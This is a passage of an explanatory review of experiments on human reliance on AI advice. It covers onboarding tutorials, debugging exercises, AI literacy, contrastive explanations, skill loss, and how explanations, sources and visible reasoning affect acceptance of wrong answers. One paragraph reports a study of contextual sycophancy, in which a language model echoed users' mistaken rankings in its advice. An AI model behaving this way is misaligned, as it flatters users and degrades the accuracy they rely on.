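| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

People who had overrated themselves improved on all three measures, though none of the gains met the researchers' strict significance threshold for testing four hypotheses. People who had underrated themselves got significantly worse on all three. Both groups estimated their own scores more accurately after the tutorial, and their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

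Regression to the mean could have produced much of this without a tutorial. Some people who do badly on six questions were unlucky, so low scorers as a group tend to do better on the next six. High scorers tend to do worse, because some of them were lucky. People who overrated themselves disproportionately had low scores, and people who underrated themselves had mostly scored well. In the second batch, the two groups scored 51% and 55%, close to each other and to the 57% average for all participants over both batches.

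The improvement in self-assessment has the same weakness. The analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average error of the remaining people was likely to fall anyway. The researchers also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the gain in accuracy among people who had overrated themselves. But the self-assessment measure includes the actual score, so anyone who gets more questions right overrates themselves less unless their estimate rises too.

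The paper does not report before-and-after results for the participants who had no tutorial, which could have shown how much people change without one. It does compare everyone's results on the second batch, and finds no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or reliance. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial's help to one group and harm to the other cancelled out. That is possible, but the result would also be the same if the tutorial had affected nobody.

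Explanations of the AI's advice didn't help either. Half of the participants saw highlights on the five phrases that a language model trained on such questions had given most weight. The highlights had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy, and did not add to the effect of the tutorial. Only 28% of the people who saw them rated them better than "slightly helpful". Readers still had to work out how the phrases fitted together and whether the reasoning was valid. The method could also produce highlights for any of the four options, so wrong answers came with highlights too.

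### Why one lesson can help one person and harm another

A tutorial like this could plausibly have opposite effects on different people, though the experiment does not prove that this one did. Suppose an AI gets 70% of questions right, and neither Ana nor Ben can tell which of its answers are wrong. Ana ignores the AI because she overrates herself, while Ben always follows it because he underrates himself. Both then take a four-question tutorial in which the AI happens to get only two right.

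| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy without the AI | 50% | 60% |
| Believed accuracy before the tutorial | 80% | 40% |
| Result before | Ignores the AI: 50% right | Follows the AI: 70% right |
| Tutorial score | 2 of 4, same as the AI | 3 of 4, better than the AI |
| Result after | Follows the AI half the time: 60% right | Ignores the AI: 60% right |

Ana gains ten percentage points and Ben loses ten, even though Ben's opinion of himself has become slightly more accurate. He used to rate himself 20 points too low and now rates himself 15 points too high. The tutorial hurt him by making the AI look worse than it is, which skewed his comparison of himself with it. His earlier decisions were good only because he underrated himself, and he no longer does.

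The real tutorial had a similar flaw. The AI was wrong on half of the tutorial questions but on only a third of the other questions. He and colleagues suggest that people who had underrated themselves either became overconfident or lost trust in the AI after seeing it fail. Average trust in the AI hardly changed after the tutorial (from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale). That counts somewhat against the second explanation, though an average can hide opposite changes in different people.

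The researchers recommend tutorials that show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. Ben's case suggests that the examples should also include the AI's mistakes about as often as they occur in practice, and if they do not, the teacher should say so clearly. It may be better to test learners first and give the tutorial only to those who need it. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which a lesson on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but had no effect on the others.

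### Debugging the AI

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) expected that people who searched for faults in an AI's advice and explanations would learn that neither is always reliable, and then judge each piece of advice more critically. Unlike onboarding, this debugging exercise did not identify the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

The 234 online participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They had written guidelines, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives and genuine ones describe rooms and locations more concretely. The AI was right on eight reviews out of ten, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The experiment had three steps:

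1. Participants judged ten reviews, first alone and then with the AI's verdict and ten highlighted words. They estimated how many verdicts were right.
2. They debugged eight reviews. Each highlighted word had a colour on a five-step scale from "deceptive" to "genuine". Participants changed any colours that seemed wrong and said whether the verdict was correct. They then saw which changes they had missed and whether the AI had been right.
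3. They judged ten more reviews and estimated the AI's accuracy again.

For the debugging step, the researchers chose eight reviews so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four, and the highlights were useful in half of the cases and useless in the rest. One group saw the reviews in random order, another saw the AI's best work first, and a third saw its worst work first. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

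The debugging exercise did not improve reliance. The table shows the results for everyone who did it, and then for those who saw the AI's weaknesses first.

| | All debuggers: before | All debuggers: after | Weaknesses first: before | Weaknesses first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Relative self-reliance | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

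Participants who did the debugging exercise followed less of the AI's correct advice and got no better at resisting its wrong advice. The fall in their accuracy was statistically significant. They seem to have become more reluctant to follow the AI without becoming better at spotting its errors.

The group that saw weaknesses first also lowered its estimate of the AI from 6.0 right verdicts out of ten to 5.6, when the true figure was eight. The group that saw the best work first raised its estimate slightly, from 5.9 to 6.1. He and colleagues conclude that a bad first impression can lead to under-reliance, which fits earlier research on first impressions of AI systems. But their evidence for an order effect is weak, because the groups did not differ significantly. The debuggers' reliance also did not change significantly more than the control group's. The session lasted 51 minutes on average,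 so some of the decline may come from tiredness.

The exercise may have failed because it corrected overconfidence in the AI, which most participants didn't have. Before debugging, they already thought the AI was right only about six times out of ten. They judged themselves more accurately, expecting on average about 6.6 right final answers out of ten, close to what they achieved. They needed to learn that the AI was better than they thought, but then they watched it fail on half of the debugging reviews.

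The quarter of participants who judged reviews worst in the first batch had the lowest opinion of the AI. They estimated that it got 4.7 verdicts out of ten right, while the quarter who did best estimated 6.9. Without feedback, people can judge an AI only by comparing its answers with their own. Someone who guesses at random will agree with the AI about half the time and may conclude that it is right about half the time. A person's view of the AI therefore depends partly on their view of themselves, and correcting only one of these views may not be enough.

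An early failure led the Berlin students to check more, but they had readings to check against. A hotel review has no such readings, so a person who doubts the AI's verdict can rely only on their own weak judgement. The highlights did little to help people check, even after people corrected them. The feedback counted a highlight as wrong when it conflicted with the guidelines, even though the highlight might have accurately shown which word influenced the AI.

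### Does knowing about AI improve self-assessment?

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) seems to suggest that "AI literacy" makes people worse judges of how well they work with AI, although schools and employers often hope that general lessons about AI will make them better ones. In the first experiment, 246 people answered 20 law-school logic questions with ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" (Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*).

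That claim is too strong. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so rated understanding accounts statistically for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. A correlation also cannot show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Participants rated their own understanding, and people who rate themselves generously on one question may do the same on another. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of self-ratings.

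It is also doubtful that using AI made people overestimate themselves more. In the second experiment, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and a comparison group without it by 3.9. The source of the error may have differed, though. Participants in the first experiment thought ChatGPT alone would have got about 18 of the 20 questions right, when it averaged 13.7. They thought they would have got fewer than 12 right without it. So they seem to have overrated the AI more than themselves, whereas the people judging hotel reviews underrated it. A lesson about AI's mistakes might suit the ChatGPT users but harm the people judging reviews. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, likewise argues that errors of self-assessment can lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on the circumstances.

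Self-rated knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for tested knowledge. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a review found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's self-ratings with their test results and found a correlation of 0.055. All three came from one research programme, so the true figure is uncertain. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, among 288 teachers in Taiwan.

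The Welsch quotation is therefore better read as being about people who believe they understand AI. Tested knowledge may work differently. Verí describes a study in which a knowledge test predicted people's performance with AI better than their self-ratings did. But that study measured performance, and people can perform well without knowing how well they have done.

It is also unclear whether training in AI literacy improves self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues grouped teachers by how their self-ratings compared with their test scores. A group that overrated itself appeared only among teachers who had already studied AI literacy, yet the paper's discussion links such study to more balanced self-assessment. The teachers took the survey only once, so it could not show what the training had changed.

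There are few experiments on teaching, and their results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 experiment in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking. The feedback did not significantly improve how well the 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test. On average, they underestimated their scores with or without the feedback, so people do not always overestimate their performance.

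When people talk with a language model, their own mistakes can also influence its advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to write better prompts. Afterwards, the AI repeated users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. But users' errors still spread into its replies, which lowered both the quality of the advice and the users' final performance. People who overrate their own answers may then take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though it is partly repeating what they told it.

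## Explaining the user's likely mistake: the exercise-recommendation experiment

Most of the lessons described so far taught people about the AI, for example that it was weak in certain subjects. As the fake-review task showed, this helps little if people can't judge the answers themselves. People who learn the task may be able to spot the AI's mistakes, and can also cope when the AI isn't available.

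In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a task through the explanations that come with AI advice. They predicted which wrong answer people were likely to choose, then explained why the AI's suggestion was better. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the AI chose one option rather than a named alternative, called the foil. People often have a foil in mind when they ask a question. For example, "Why did you take the train?" could mean "rather than fly" or "rather than stay at home", which need different answers.

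### Explanations without recommendations

Earlier experiments had suggested that people learn little from explanations shown alongside the answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Three questions relied on each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. People answered the first and third without help, and the second with or without a simulated AI.

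The table shows how much people improved after the first question, as a share of the possible improvement. For example, going from 60% right to 80% right counts as 0.50. The last column covers facts for which people had no AI and learned only whether their answer was right.

| What the AI showed | Gain with AI | Later gain without AI | Later gain if they never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
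| Both, after the person's own first answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped while the AI was present, but only explanations without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than having no AI. People who read only that avocados are high in fat had to work out which meal this pointed to, while those who also saw a recommendation could copy it.

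Each row comes from a separate experiment with between 221 and 268 people. Most participants in the first were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, which could have affected the comparison. But Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with only volunteers and got the same result. The AI was always right, which is a more serious limitation because the experiments can't show how people would cope with a wrong explanation and no recommendation.

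These explanations were already weakly contrastive, because they mentioned only the differences between the two meals. So contrast alone was not enough to teach people when they could also see a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues kept the recommendation and tried to make the contrast more relevant to what the person was probably thinking.

### How the explanation is built

Their participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, based on the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The system that produced the explanations has four parts:

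1. The task model recommends an exercise. It scores each one on intensity, goals and preferences, with weights learned from 322 comparisons made by an expert in human movement.
2. The human model predicts what people would choose. It uses the same criteria, but with weights learned from 100 choices by 20 online workers. The foil is its highest-scoring exercise other than the expert's choice.
3. The contrast module works out where the two exercises differ.
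4. A language model, GPT-4, puts the differences into words and adds linking facts, such as that running is a cardio exercise.

The contrast module uses this formula:

Δ = w ∘ g(x, y_AI) − w ∘ g(x, y_foil)

Here x is the fictional person, y_AI is the AI's suggestion and y_foil is the foil. The function g lists how well an exercise suits the person on each criterion, and w lists the expert's weights. The symbol ∘ multiplies each fit by its weight. A positive entry in Δ is a reason to prefer the AI's suggestion, and a negative entry is a reason to prefer the foil. The explanation leaves out criteria where the difference is zero.

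One of the paper's examples is Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Fit of pilates | Fit of resistance training | Weighted difference |
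|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 2 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Suitable intensity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor group activity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pilates wins by one point, and only two of the four criteria matter to the comparison. In paraphrase, the two kinds of explanation are:

| Ordinary explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|
| Pilates is gentle enough for Natalie's fitness. It builds strength and flexibility, which are her goals. People usually do it in groups and can do it indoors, as she prefers. | Many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle. But pilates does much more for flexibility, and Natalie wants both. |

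Someone about to choose resistance training could agree with the whole ordinary explanation and still not see what was wrong with their own choice, whereas the contrastive explanation includes that information.

However, the human model predicts only what people choose, not why. The explanation would help someone who had overlooked Natalie's wish to be more flexible, but not someone who had rejected pilates as too strenuous for her, since it doesn't mention intensity.

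### Better unaided scores, but the same over-reliance

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and analysed the results of 628. Each person answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions, or 71.4%. The final unaided scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions.

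| Condition | Final unaided score | Over-reliance when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil did significantly better on the final questions than people who had seen ordinary explanations. The gap was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. The effect is modest, but it came from only 14 practice questions.

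Ordinary explanations may also have taught people something. Their seven-point advantage over no AI was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it was almost as large as the further gain from contrastive explanations. Comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable, though, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% during the main task only from the AI groups. This probably made all the AI groups look better. It matters less when comparing the two kinds of explanation, since the same rule applied to both.

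Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI recommended the wrong exercise, people chose it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large difference unlikely. Across the AI groups, people got 14% of these questions right, compared with 29% for people without AI.

Overall scores with AI were also similar, at 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones, both below the 71% people would have scored by always accepting the AI's recommendation. Together, these figures imply that people in both groups chose the AI's exercise about three-quarters of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. They were only slightly selective, and contrastive explanations did not detectably help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

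### The AI made the mistakes people were likely to make

The way the researchers created the AI's errors makes the over-reliance results harder to interpret. When the AI had to be wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that the human model ranked as most likely, and the foil was the next most likely wrong exercise. For Natalie, a wrong AI would have suggested resistance training and explained why it was better than, say, boxing, without mentioning pilates, the right answer.

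The experiment therefore counts some people as over-relying who would have chosen the AI's wrong exercise without seeing its advice. The paper doesn't report how often people without AI chose the same exercises, so readers can't tell how much of the 58% the AI caused. The fall in correct answers from 29% to 14% is better evidence that the AI's advice did harm.

Contrastive explanations also had little chance to expose an error in this design, because they compared two wrong options. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing cases where the foil is better than the AI's suggestion. In those cases, naming the right answer might help people notice it, but the explanation would also give reasons against it.

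An AI that makes the same mistakes as its users is realistic in some settings, such as when developers train it on people's past decisions. It is also a demanding test, since people have little reason to question advice that matches their first thought. People might over-rely less on an AI whose errors look strange to them.

The experiment also does not show whether learning the task helps people catch bad advice later. The AI's four errors came at random points during the 14 practice questions, when people were still learning, and the final questions had no AI. Another round with a faulty AI would have tested whether people who had learned more also rejected more of its wrong suggestions.

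Asking people to decide before seeing the advice, as one of the forcing designs in the meal-planning experiment did, did not reduce over-reliance here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive than an ordinary explanation. People who decided first also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a predicted foil before deciding.

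### Did the foil have to be a likely mistake?

If people learn because an explanation anticipates their mistake, a predicted foil should work better than a random one. Final scores were 47% with predicted foils and 41% with random ones, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.09). The benefit of predicting the mistake is therefore the least certain part of the paper's case, although the title emphasises it.

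The random foils may have been too good for a clear test. Every exercise on the list had some benefits, so a randomly chosen one could still be a plausible mistake. The predicted foils were also imperfect. Given two exercises, the human model correctly predicted which one people preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants in the earlier data collection had often disagreed, so no single foil could suit everyone.

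Many other systems use the AI's own second choice as the foil, which requires no data about people. In a separate check, Buçinca and colleagues found that this method would have given the same foil as their human model about 63% of the time. They did not test the simpler method on participants, so it may work nearly as well as the human model.

Naming a foil also has a drawback. When people rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. The screen described both as what "many people" would choose. That was untrue of many random foils and may have made them more attractive.

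Some researchers have looked for better ways to find the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, recommends letting users name the alternative they expected. Its participants reported higher trust and better understanding with contrastive explanations, but neither result shows that they could tell when the system was wrong. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026), Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues infer a person's misconception from how that person carries out a long task. They report that their system corrected 90% of misconceptions in a user study. Their method is closer to diagnosing an individual than to predicting an average person's choice, but the study measured people's errors in the task, not whether they caught the AI's errors.

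Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the findings on contrastive explanations as inconsistent. Differences between people may be one reason. Buçinca and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure open-minded thinking, which includes being willing to weigh evidence against one's own view. The more open-minded half scored 52% after contrastive explanations with a predicted foil and 40% after ordinary ones. The other half scored 42% and 38%, respectively. The benefit looks three times as large for the more open-minded half, but the researchers did not directly test this difference.

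Need for Cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking, made almost no difference after contrastive explanations, with final scores of 49% and 47%. In Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking had learned significantly more from explanations without a recommendation. Perhaps the trait mattered less here because contrastive explanations spelled out the comparison and left people less to work out.

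### Does the learning last?

The final questions came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows only short-term learning. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a longer version. In the closest long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real in three sessions over four weeks. When someone was wrong, a chatbot argued against their answer with evidence.

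People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot about an item, but they did not get better at judging new items alone. Their accuracy at the start of a session was 6.8 points lower in week four than in week one, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points over the same period. Rani and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline.

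The tasks also differ in how much learning one answer helps with the next. Someone who learns that pilates improves flexibility can use that fact for every later character who wants to be more flexible. In the headline task, knowing that one headline is false helps little with the next, unless the person also learns how to check headlines.

Other studies have tested whether people lose skill after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned 354 people to solve 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then gave everyone three more without it. Those who had used the AI did worse on the last three and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that across this research team's trials, which had 1,222 participants in total, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions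 instead of hints. But people chose what to ask for, so those who asked for solutions may have been weaker or less motivated to begin with.

The same review describes two trials with delayed tests, which had opposite results. In one, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. In the other, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test after 45 days. How people use the AI may explain part of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help lowered later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

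Evidence from professional work is weaker. In one study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterward. Researchers dispute that this shows a loss of skill, because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

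All this research concerns how well people do without AI, but that ability is only part of what they need to catch its mistakes. People can also learn the wrong things from AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with help from an AI. Its advice was always right, but one group received wrong explanations. The table shows how many buildings people classified correctly afterwards, without AI.

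| Earlier help | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Advice only | 65% |
| Advice with right explanations | 73% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 63% |

Advice alone seems to have taught people something here, perhaps because people can learn from a correctly labelled picture. Spitzer and colleagues write in their abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, but the group that saw them did not score significantly lower than the other groups with AI. The evidence of harm was clearer when people were asked to describe the three styles in their own words. Those who had read wrong explanations gave significantly less accurate descriptions than those who had seen only the advice.

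## When the explanation may be wrong: language-model answers

When a language model gets an answer wrong, it usually still writes an argument for it, as fluently as when it is right. Unlike a maze path that runs through a wall, the argument may show no sign of the error, and people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

The argument a model gives for its answer is also not a reliable record of how it reached that answer, although many users assume it is. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a model's answers people use to decide whether to believe them.

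### How people judged ChatGPT's answers

The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants thought aloud as they worked. They could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and people agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and people still agreed with it in nine of those. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.2 on a seven-point scale) as when they agreed with a right one (6.0).

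Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up messages, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight, so the further conversation raised confidence more often than it corrected an answer.

Participants said that explanations, contradictions and sources affected how much they relied on an answer. In one puzzle, they had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer before checking the sources and noticing the mistake. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. These cases are too few to prove anything,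 but they helped in deciding what to test next.

### What explanations and sources changed

The controlled experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance with real language models, and half of the responses were wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants got no feedback.

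Each response gave an answer alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's. The bottom row is the average accuracy these figures imply.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
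| Final answers right | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the true answers were surprising. Adding explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by about five, though the smaller increase is less certain. Adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising d′, a measure of this ability, from −0.33 with the answer alone to 0.15.

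The best format depends on how often the AI is right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real models are right much more than 50% of the time. If people accepted right answers and wrong answers from a better AI as often as they did in the study, they would be more accurate with both an explanation and sources than with sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would get about 69% right with both and 65% with sources alone, though with both they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

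Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, so any benefit they got from the sources came without opening them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of answers right, people who had links but didn't click got 24%, and people without links got 19.5%. The clickers may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on each question, which most people would avoid if the effort account is right. Some links were informative even unopened. For example, Theta wrongly denied that the eye has more than a million moving parts, but the address of one source listed below its answer mentioned over two million working parts.

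The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind links. Poor links could therefore do the same harm as a fluent but wrong explanation.

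### A contradiction that gives the error away

One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's wrong response said yes, and explained that Brazil has over 213 million people and South America around 430 million. A reader can test the answer against those figures:

1. Two-thirds of 430 million is about 287 million.
2. Brazil's 213 million is about 74 million short of that.
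3. Brazil's share is 213 ÷ 430, or just under 50%.

A reader in the habit of comparing the conclusion with the evidence can spot the error without knowing anything about Brazil. Theta's correct answer to the same question used almost the same figures, 213 million and 440 million, but drew the opposite conclusion.

Other wrong explanations contained no contradictions to alert the reader. For example, when asked whether all people are born with fingerprints, Theta answered yes and described how fingerprints form before birth and why even identical twins have different ones. The explanation omits a rare genetic condition that leaves people without fingerprints, and a reader who has never heard of the condition cannot notice the omission.

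Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 right ones did. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The difference is significant, but people still accepted most of the answers that their own explanations disproved. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. An experiment that added contradictions to some copies of the same explanation would test whether the contradictions caused the doubt.

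### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

Contradictions were a reliable warning in that experiment because they appeared only in wrong answers. An AI can also give the right answer with a bad explanation. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) separated errors in the answer from errors in the explanation in a study of 136 people who identified birds in photographs.

Participants first named each bird on their own, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change theirs. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some people got a written description of the bird's features, and others got three photographs that were supposed to show the species the AI had named. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Two birds from the study illustrate the four combinations of right or wrong answers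 with correct or incorrect explanations.

| | Photographs fit the AI's answer | Photographs do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: a Nashville warbler | Three Nashville warblers | Three birds of other species |
| AI is wrong: it calls a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler | Three orange-crowned warblers | Three Tennessee warblers |

Each person saw three birds for each combination of a right or wrong AI answer and an explanation that did or didn't fit it, so the fit was no guide to whether the AI was right. It influenced people anyway, because three matching photographs made a wrong answer look well supported. When the AI was wrong, experienced birdwatchers kept 29% of their initially right answers if the photographs fitted the AI's answer, and 57% if they didn't.

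The same habit did harm when the AI was right. The share of their own mistakes that less experienced participants corrected was 26 percentage points lower when the photographs did not fit. With written descriptions, the difference was only three points. A description that gives a species the wrong head colour is harder to notice than a row of unrelated birds. One passage of the paper contradicts these figures by saying that less experienced people did better with ill-fitting explanations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But their overall accuracy was also lower with ill-fitting photographs (37%) than with fitting ones (49%), although the AI was right equally often in both cases.

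People therefore seem to take the fit between an answer and its explanation as a sign that the answer is right, much as the used-car participants did with agreement between two partial verdicts. Teaching people to look for contradictions will help only if contradictions are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

### If contradictions become rarer

Even a valid warning sign becomes less useful as models improve. The first column below applies the rates in Kim's experiment to 1,000 answers. The second describes a hypothetical later model that makes fewer mistakes and rarely contradicts itself.

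| Per 1,000 answers | Kim's experiment | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers with a contradiction | 125 | 5 |
| Wrong answers without one | 375 | 95 |
| Chance that a consistent answer is wrong | 43% | 9.5% |

Someone who catches every contradiction would find a quarter of the first model's errors but only one in 20 of the later model's. With the later model, they would see a contradiction only once in 200 answers, too rarely to keep up the habit of looking. Any reassurance they took from consistency would have little basis, since it lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 9.5%.

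Contradictions may have been unusually common in the experiment. To get wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked a model why the wrong answer was correct, which could produce an explanation that conflicted with facts later in the same response. They found that these responses resembled those the model gave when simply asked the question, but they did not compare how often each kind contained contradictions.

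People can still learn a useful procedure, such as checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion and opening a source for the most important claim. The procedure isn't tied to how a particular model behaves, but people must be willing to take the time and have something to check the answer against.

### Visible reasoning and arguments on both sides

If wrong answers are no longer easy to recognize, designers can try to supply other cues. Many models now generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this reasoning with other explanations on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly could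 not solve the problems themselves.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments on both sides did, although the paper concludes that only arguments on both sides helped. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides made people more cautious than the full reasoning did, which is preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements,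 so differences of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance.

The participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result for ordinary explanations. On law-school logic questions, people got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's prediction and 72.5% when a language model also explained it. With explanations, they agreed more often with right predictions and recovered more often from wrong ones, though they still recovered from fewer than half. The explanations therefore helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, since accepting every prediction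 would have scored only 60%, the AI's own accuracy.

Unlike the question about fingerprints, logic questions contain all the information a reader needs to check an argument. That can't be the whole reason, because researcher-written arguments for wrong answers misled people on the same kind of question in Bansal's experiment. The quality of the argument for a wrong answer may matter as much as the type of question.

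### Stated uncertainty

A model can also show how unsure it is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw it in one of three forms:

- a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model itself had estimated
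- a percentage for each step of the argument, also estimated by the model
- shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

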